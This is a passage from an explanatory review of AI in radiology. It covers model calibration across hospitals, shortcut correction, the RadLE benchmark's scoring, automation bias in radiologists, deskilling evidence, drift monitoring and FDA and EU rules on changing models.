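For a collapsed lung, DenseNet had the higher AUC at Stanford and ResNet had the higher AUC in Boston. The researchers conclude that the best model at one hospital may not be the best at another, which is plausible but weakly supported by this result. The Stanford test set of 202 X-rays contained only about seven collapsed lungs (3.5%), and the two networks' confidence intervals overlap at both hospitals. The ranking did not change for fluid. The researchers had also used the same X-rays to choose which version of each network to keep, which makes the Stanford results look better than they should.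 The fall in AUC for fluid between Stanford and Boston is better supported, because the intervals for the two hospitals don't overlap.

ResNet's calibration error (ECE) for fluid rose from 0.100 at Stanford to 0.181 in Boston, where its outputs were off by an average of 18 percentage points. The true deterioration may be larger, because small tests inflate the ECE and the Stanford test had only 202 scans, compared with 1,702 for fluid in Boston. With the study's 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an expected ECE of about 0.085 on the Stanford test and 0.03 on the Boston test. Much of the Stanford figure could therefore be noise. Differences in labelling may have contributed to the rise, since the training data counted uncertain mentions of fluid as positive and the Boston test left them out.

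Calibration for collapsed lung improved in Boston, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the higher prevalence there (5.9%). But even with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.022, ResNet's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.833. When a disease is rare, a model can be well calibrated on average and still be very confident in the few answers it gets wrong.

The researchers also tried a standard correction called temperature scaling, which divides the network's score $z$ by a constant $T$ before converting it to a probability:

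$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

The researchers chose $T$ using the Stanford X-rays and got values between 0.746 and 0.820. Any $T$ below 1 moves every output away from 0.5, which makes the network more confident in every answer, right or wrong. At 0.746, an output of 0.80 becomes 0.87. In Boston, this barely changed the ECE, but average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and disease, for example from 0.721 to 0.764 for ResNet on fluid. The researchers present this increase as a safety finding, but any $T$ below 1 would have caused it. The more useful result is that a correction fitted at one hospital brought no clear benefit at the other.

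In most of the comparisons, calibration was worse on the 149 Boston X-rays with no other recorded disease than on those with other diseases. Most diseased patients in the Stanford archive had several conditions at once, so an X-ray with a single disease was less like the training data, even though a radiologist might expect it to be easier. A hospital therefore can't rely on its doctors' sense of which scans are unusual to predict where a model's confidence will be wrong.

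### Shortcuts as miscalibration between groups

A model can rely on a shortcut because it is well calibrated. Suppose that in the archive, 75% of patients with a chest drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of patients without a drain. A model that is calibrated in both groups must give higher outputs, on average, to patients with drains. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, propose correcting each group's outputs as if collapsed lung were equally common in both, so that the drain itself no longer counts as evidence.

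The formula is the same as for moving a model to a hospital with a different prevalence. If both groups are converted to a prevalence of 50%, an output of 0.75 for a patient with a drain means odds of 3, which the correction divides by 3, giving a probability of 0.50. An output of 0.40 for a patient without a drain means odds of 0.67, which the correction multiplies by 3, giving odds of 2 and a probability of 0.67. The patient without a drain now has the higher probability.

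Kina and Petersen built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. They then tested an ordinary DenseNet on two comparisons. Its AUC was 0.995 when only the patients with collapsed lungs had drains, and 0.23, far worse than chance, when only the healthy patients had them. After they recalibrated the two groups separately, the AUC was 0.73 in both comparisons. Kina and Petersen write in their discussion that recalibration raised both figures, but the first fell from 0.995. This fall matters little because the drains had produced most of that score.

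Since recalibration changed only the outputs, the network must already have been using some real signs of a collapsed lung. This is useful for hospitals that use large pretrained models whose weights they can't change, and the method also improved two such models. But an AUC of 0.73 is still mediocre. The test had only 100 X-rays, and the drain labels came from another network, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images. The researchers used only the X-rays for which that network's predictions had the highest confidence.

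The corrected output of 0.50 describes what the rest of the image adds, not the patient's probability of disease. In that archive, a patient with a drain and an uncorrected output of 0.75 did have a 75% chance of a collapsed lung. The corrected output may be more useful to a doctor who already knows about the drain. To apply the right correction, the hospital also has to know whether each new patient has a drain. Like rebalancing, the method can't be used on a shortcut that nobody has identified.

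### Radiology's Last Exam

General vision-language models usually give a diagnosis in words rather than a probability, so testers have to ask them how confident they are. The confidence they state is open to doubt, because in earlier tests such models confidently described scans that did not exist. The best-known test of whether these models can identify doubtful cases is Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India.

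The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* did not measure the models' confidence. Its prompt told them to give only a diagnosis, without any statement of uncertainty. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected difficult cases from radiologists and trainees, and two experienced radiologists selected 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case was a single image that was supposed to be enough for one definite diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. Wrong answers lost no points, so a guess never scored lower than admitting doubt.

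Four radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 was the best model at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. Three months after those tests, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that Google's new Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same 50 cases through its web interface. Through the programming interface, it averaged 57% over three runs, with scores from 52% to 60%.

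It is less clear that Gemini 3 Pro beat the trainees. The first paper also gives the trainees' scores by type of scan: 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays. These average 56%, which is inconsistent with the overall figure of 45%. If 56% is right, Gemini 3 Pro only matched the trainees, though its improvement on GPT-5 is large either way.

#### RadLE 2.0

The second version, from July 2026, has 200 cases and allows "I don't know" as an answer. Models and radiologists must rate their confidence in any other answer from 0 to 4. The lab compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly equal to the radiologists'.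 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at passing the right cases to a human. The lab has announced a full scientific paper.

Suvrankar Datta, who leads the lab, explained the scoring in an interview with ReachMD, a medical broadcaster. The confidence rating counts as points gained if the diagnosis is right and as points lost if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. (On 200 cases, a maximum of 4 points each would give 800, so the published scale of 2,000 must use other weights.) If a correct answer gains $c$ points, a wrong one loses $c$ and the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is

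$$pc - (1-p)c = (2p-1)\,c$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.5. Someone who is 60% sure can expect to gain 0.8 points by answering with a confidence of 4, but someone who is 40% sure can expect to lose 0.8 and should say "I don't know" instead.

Two readers with the same knowledge can therefore get very different scores. Suppose a fully confident answer gains 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, and "I don't know" scores zero. A reader who answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right scores 400. A second reader would give the same answers but says "I don't know" on 80 cases, 60 of which would have been wrong. That reader gets 100 right and 20 wrong, and scores 800 despite making fewer correct diagnoses. The Decoder reports that several models would have done much better by declining more often, especially openly available models and those trained for medicine,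 which tried to answer nearly every case.

The score doesn't test calibration in the strict sense. With equal gains and losses, a reader who is 60% sure should claim full confidence, because that earns 0.8 points on average, while a rating of 1 earns only 0.2. The intermediate ratings are never the best choice. The score also makes answering worthwhile at any probability above 50%, which is a low threshold for medicine, where few hospitals would accept a diagnosis that is 55% likely to be right. To raise the threshold to a probability $t$, a wrong answer has to lose $t/(1-t)$ times as many points as a correct one earns, or 9 times as many for a threshold of 90%. The models might rank differently under that rule.

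#### Hard cases and overconfidence

Datta says the cases in the second version of RadLE were "really tough", and the lab deliberately chose hard ones for the first. RadLE scores are therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary scans, and selecting hard cases also makes any reader look more overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reader is 80% sure of the diagnosis on each of 1,000 scans and gets 800 right. A test made up of the 200 scans the reader got wrong and 100 of the others would show 33% accuracy at 80% confidence. Choosing cases that are hard in general, instead of cases a particular reader got wrong, also makes the reader look more overconfident, but by a smaller amount.

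Human readers show the same pattern. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), describes an Israeli study in which professionals correctly diagnosed about 37% of difficult X-rays while remaining very confident. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose the cases. But a model that abstains also selects for difficulty, because it sends clinicians the scans that are hardest for it, and some of those will be hard for people too. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that clinicians who also see the model's reasoning may accept its wrong suggestions. A hospital that plans to rely on referral therefore needs to measure its clinicians' accuracy on the referred cases, which may be much lower than on ordinary scans.

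## Clinical oversight and monitoring in use

An AI model can refer doubtful cases to a clinician, read every scan alongside a radiologist, sort scans by risk, draft reports, or clear some scans that nobody else reads. The choice among these arrangements matters for safety because it determines which of the model's errors a person could catch.

### Four working arrangements

Where two radiologists read each mammogram, as in Sweden, AI can replace one of them as an independent second reader. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes this from triage and from concurrent assistance, in which the radiologist sees the AI's marks before deciding. A radiologist who reads without seeing the AI output can find a cancer that the AI missed. If the AI raises a false alarm, the two readings disagree, and radiologists can discuss the case and dismiss the alarm.

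In triage, the AI's score determines how soon or how many times radiologists read a scan, as in the MASAI trial. Someone still looks at every scan, but the proportion with cancer differs between groups. Suppose 700 of 100,000 women have cancer and the AI places 10,000 women in a high-risk group that includes 630 of the cancers. About one in 16 women in that group has cancer, compared with about one in 1,300 of the 90,000 women in the low-risk group. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that a list enriched with cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. The threshold could shift the other way in the low-risk group, where a reader might go weeks without seeing a cancer.

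A vision-language model can write a draft report for the radiologist to correct and sign. If the draft wrongly describes fluid around the left lung, the radiologist can check there and delete the sentence. A missed nodule is harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to it. To find it, the radiologist has to read the whole scan as if there were no draft, which takes away much of the time saved. Drafts also need a lot of correction, since reviewers judged about a third of those from Harrison.Rad 1 unacceptable.

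Finally, AI can be the sole reader of low-risk scans. In the example above, this would remove 90% of the reading but leave 70 cancers that no radiologist sees. A hospital could have radiologists check a random 2% of the scans read only by AI, but those 1,800 mammograms would contain between one and two cancers on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none.

| Arrangement | If the AI misses a cancer | If the AI raises a false alarm |
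|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The radiologist may find it independently | A discussion can dismiss it |
| Triage | A radiologist may find it, but expects few cancers in that pile | The radiologists who read the scan can dismiss it |
| Draft report | The radiologist finds it only by reading the whole scan | The radiologist can check the finding and delete it |
| Sole reader of low-risk scans | Nobody looks until symptoms appear or the next scan is due | The scan goes to a radiologist, who can dismiss it |

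### A thousand cancers

Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer. The AI misses 100 of them, and a clinician working alone would miss 200. If their errors are independent and either one can flag a case, the number missed by both is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 20$$

A clinician who accepts every answer from the AI misses the same 100 cancers it does, so the human reading adds nothing. The result is worse if the clinician accepts every AI negative but personally judges the flagged scans and wrongly dismisses 20% of the 900 flagged cancers. The clinician then misses another 180, for a total of 280, which is more than they would have missed without AI.

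The figure of 20 depends heavily on the assumption that the AI and the clinician miss cancers independently. If the clinician misses a share $m$ of the 100 cancers that the AI missed, $100m$ remain undetected. Small or faint cancers are hard for both readers, so $m$ is probably above 0.2. If all of the AI's 100 misses are among the clinician's 200, all 100 go undetected. A hospital therefore learns more from measuring $m$ than from knowing how accurate the AI and the clinician are separately.

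Letting either reader flag a case also causes more false alarms. If the AI and the clinician each wrongly flag 5% of 100,000 healthy people, again independently, 9,750 people get a flag instead of 5,000. Discussing the disputed cases reduces this number, but it can also lead clinicians to dismiss real cancers.

#### Brain aneurysms on CT

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwell Health in the United States ran an FDA-cleared detector made by Aidoc on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels to look for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Radiologists read the same scans as part of normal care, without access to the AI results. The AI found 55 true cases that the radiologists had not reported, an increase of 39%. Its sensitivity was higher than the radiologists' (84.6% compared with 71.8%), but its positive predictive value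 was lower (78.2% compared with 92.7%).

These percentages work out to about 141 aneurysms found by the radiologists and 166 by the AI, including 111 found by both. That makes a total of 196, which doesn't include any aneurysms that both missed, so the sensitivities are probably somewhat too high. If the radiologists and the AI missed aneurysms independently of each other, there would be about 15 that both missed, and more if the same ones are hard for both to find.

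The AI also raised about 46 false alarms, so radiologists who saw its output would have had to accept the 55 correct extra flags and reject almost as many wrong ones. The study is good evidence that the AI finds aneurysms radiologists overlook, but it did not test whether radiologists can tell the correct flags from the wrong ones. The 39% gain is therefore the most the combination could achieve on these scans. The figures also do not show how many of the 55 patients benefited, since some aneurysms never burst.

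### Wrong advice on mammograms

Several experiments have tested how seeing an AI system's output affects radiologists' judgments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

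| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence one would otherwise have acted on. Averaged over the 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the very experienced radiologists scored about 71% and the inexperienced ones about 62%. Copying every suggestion without looking at the mammograms would have scored 70%.

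*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, considers the experiment internally strong but warns against applying its figures directly to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment also compares readings made with correct AI suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, rather than readings with and without AI. In addition, a rating in the wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer.

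In a newer study of a commercial product, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The final test set had 60 cases. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. At those rates, of the 100 cancers that the AI misses in the earlier example, the clinician would also miss 61 when using AI, compared with 29 without it.

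Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers scrutinized these cancers slightly less when they had AI, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The differences in gaze were statistically significant but tiny, so they probably explain only part of the fall. The readers may have looked at the right spot and dismissed it.

Some reliance on a good system is reasonable. If a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of cancer, and an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity clears the scan, the chance falls to about 2.7%, so the radiologist is usually right to drop the suspicion. But the Nottingham team had selected cases so that the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%) and cleared only 6 of 20 normal mammograms (30%). A clear result was therefore no evidence that a woman was healthy, and readers who treated it as evidence did badly. The drop of 32 percentage points shows how an AI can mislead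 readers when it misses a cancer, but it is a poor estimate of the overall effect of AI in a screening programme, where such cases are much rarer.

The readers handled false alarms much better. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. A mark gives the reader a particular place to check for cancer, and without one the reader has nothing specific to check. Because readers can dismiss false alarms, the Nottingham team advises manufacturers to choose thresholds that minimise missed cancers without adding many more marks. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

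False alarms from AI can still mislead inexperienced scan readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 MRI examinations with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

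### Which radiologists benefit

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that choosing who gets AI assistance by seniority would not work, although a hospital might consider it if experience protects radiologists against wrong advice. The study analysed readings by 140 radiologists of 324 patients' chest X-rays, covering 15 diagnostic tasks. Of the radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with AI and 30 different ones without it, and the other 33 read the same 60 cases under both conditions.

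The radiologists gave each diagnosis a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the error as the difference in points from the reference probability. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, the change in error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. When the researchers split the radiologists at the median effect and adjusted for measurement noise, the average error fell by 0.47 points in the half that benefited more and rose by 0.36 points in the other half.

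Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI did not reliably gain more from it either. A simpler analysis, using the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, suggested that they did, with each extra point of unaided error appearing to bring 0.36 points of benefit. The link was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measurements. Reusing the cases is misleading because a radiologist who does badly on some of them partly through bad luck will probably do better on them the second time, with or without AI. A hospital testing AI on its own staff could easily make this mistake.

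The size of the AI's error on a case was a better guide, because inaccurate predictions made the radiologists less accurate overall and on half of the individual diagnoses. This is consistent with Dratsch's finding about experience, because Dratsch measured resistance to wrong advice, whereas Yu's team measured the net effect of a real model's right and wrong answers. An experienced radiologist who is slow to accept bad advice may also be slow to accept good advice. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this problem algorithmic aversion.

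### Persuasive explanations from language models

Language models can give a written argument along with a diagnosis. In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues asked ten readers to evaluate 100 chest cases from X-ray, CT, MRI or PET scans with help from a language model. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when it received clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, so it did not have to read the images itself. The older GPT-4o, which received the clinical details and the images, was right 27% of the time. Because both the model and the input changed, the study can't show which caused the improvement, although AuntMinnie credits the written descriptions.

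Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises this to 53%. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a chest wall mass as a synovial sarcoma, with a persuasive description of the mass's position and contrast uptake, and four of five readers agreed. In another, three of five readers first chose the wrong diagnosis for a lung infection, but all five chose the right one after reading the model's explanation. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

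These results complicate the usual advice on reducing automation bias. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Probabilities help only if they are calibrated at the hospital using the system. A general understanding of how a system fails may well help, but a fluent explanation of one answer can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. It is safer for radiologists to record their own answer before they see the model's, although this takes more time.

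### Signs that no clinician can see

All these experiments used diagnoses that a skilled reader can, in principle, check. When AI predicts a tumour mutation, or a future cancer in a breast that looks normal, the radiologist may have no way to tell whether the prediction is right.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients and is right about 80. A radiologist who can see the sign rejects 20 of the flags, 15 of them wrong and 5 right. Of the remaining 80 flags, 75 are correct, or 94%. A radiologist who cannot see the sign might also reject 20, but in effect at random, so about 16 of the rejected flags would be right and 4 wrong. That leaves 64 correct flags out of 80, which is still 80%. The second review therefore rejects 16 correct diagnoses without making the remaining flags more reliable.

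If the clinician in the 1,000-cancer example cannot see any of the cancers that the AI missed, $m$ is 1 and all 100 remain undetected, even if the clinician reads the scans fully independently of the AI. Training or a better workflow might reduce automation bias, but neither can help a clinician who lacks the information needed to disagree with the AI.

A clinician can still check that the scan is of adequate quality and belongs to the right patient, and can compare the model's answer with the medical history. Any further check must use something other than the image, such as a laboratory test or a different kind of scan. These tests can reveal errors in patients the model flags, but not in those it clears, unless the hospital tests some of them too. A hospital that uses such a model therefore depends much more on the model's earlier validation and on monitoring.

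### Loss of skill

Oversight also assumes that clinicians keep the skills to find the model's errors. The best-known evidence that AI may erode these skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about the last three months before AI was introduced with unaided ones from about the first three months after.

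Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and the two periods differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether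 the later patients were all randomly assigned to unaided examinations, and thinks some confounding probably remains.

Other results in the paper also leave room for doubt. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But a change in the patients would also have lowered both later rates, aided and unaided. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed after AI was introduced, from 0.062 to 0.063. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier success was partly luck.

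The researchers argue that time alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. The same argument makes a real loss of skill less plausible. It seems more likely that the doctors paid less attention on days without AI, which might be easier to reverse.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

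| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using it than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The trial also used a different AI system, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and others, likewise calls that study's result reassuring.

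The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, and nearly all of it concerns colonoscopy rather than reading scans. Neither trial addresses trainees who learn to read scans with AI from the start and never learn to read them without it.

### What a hospital can monitor

As soon as a model is in use, a hospital can track some things without knowing which patients are ill. It can record the model's inputs, including each scanner's software version, image sharpness and patients' ages, and its outputs, such as the share of scans flagged or referred. It can also count overrides, the cases in which a clinician rejects the model's answer.

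Override rates are hard to interpret. If radiologists used to reject 30% of a model's flags and now reject 10%, the model may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking.

Accuracy takes longer to measure. Biopsy results arrive within weeks and show how many of the flagged patients had cancer, but missed cancers may take two or three years to appear. Suppose a programme has 100 cancers a year and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. A year's cases would probably be enough to detect the fall, but only after the programme had waited for the missed cancers to appear. With ten cases a year of a rarer disease, the same fall would reduce the expected number of detected cases from nine to eight, a change far too small to distinguish from chance.

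The quick measures can't fill this gap. Monitoring outputs can detect a scanner upgrade that doubles the recall rate within days, but a model's outputs can hardly change when it starts missing a third of the cancers it used to find. Suppose that 0.7% of screened women have cancer and the model flags 10% of healthy women. If a new treatment changes how tumours look and sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, the share of all women flagged falls only from 10.56% to 10.35%. The programme would need roughly 190,000 scans to distinguish this drop clearly from random variation.

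#### Setting a drift alarm

A drift alarm alerts staff when a monitored figure moves too far from its usual value. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans a week and its model normally flags 10% of them. Chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{1{,}000}} = 0.95 \text{ percentage points}$$

The clinic could set the alarm at two or three standard deviations above the usual rate. The last column gives the average wait if the true rate rises to 12%.

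| Alarm sounds above | False alarms, on average | Time to detect a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9% (two standard deviations) | One every 44 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 12.8% (three standard deviations) | One every 14 years | About 5 weeks |

The lower limit detects the change sooner but produces more false alarms, which becomes a serious problem when the clinic tracks many figures. With 20 independent figures and the lower limit, 37% of weeks would have at least one false alarm, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. With the higher limit, under 3% of weeks would have one. But a clinic with only 100 scans a week would take more than a year, on average, to detect the same rise with the higher limit.

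A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small changes that last. Each week, the clinic adds the amount by which the flag rate exceeds a reference value, here 11%, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 11)$$

If the rates in four successive weeks are 12%, 12.5%, 11.5% and 12.5%, the running total of percentage points above 11% rises to 1, 2.5, 3 and 4.5. An alarm set at 4 would sound in the fourth week, although no single week exceeded 12.8%.

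Flag rates vary more in practice than in these calculations, because patients and staff also change from week to week, as Kelly and colleagues found in London. A hospital should therefore set its alarm limits from its own past data. An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a change. The model may need a new threshold, or a larger share of patients may be ill.

### Rules for changing a model

Fixing a model that has drifted often means changing software that a regulator has already reviewed. In the United States, the FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) explains how manufacturers can get such changes reviewed in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the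 application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

A manufacturer might, for example, plan to set a separate threshold for each make of mammography machine and specify in advance the test that every new threshold must pass. Mondaq notes that some modifications still require a new application. The quality of this test matters a lot because an update can improve a model in one respect and make it worse in another. The Decoder reports that the general-purpose model Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but also gives significantly more fabricated answers. A change plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to the device, so it would not apply to an upgrade of the mammography machines like the one in Scotland.

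The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *AI as health care* that new frameworks for evaluating performance in real use are still to come. It also reports that the FDA is relaxing its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can independently review. A model that relies on a sign no clinician can see would have difficulty meeting that condition.

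In the European Union, software that diagnoses disease from scans may fall under both the Medical Device Regulation and the high-risk rules of the AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* summarises the combined duties as risk management, technical documentation, clinical evaluation, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

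The high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Freshfields gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

Systems already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect will have to meet them only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and the law firm Cobalt points out that the Act does not define "substantial". A hospital could therefore still be using a diagnostic model exempt from these rules years after 2028, though the Medical Device Regulation would continue to apply. The exemption may also give manufacturers a reason to put off major improvements to older models.
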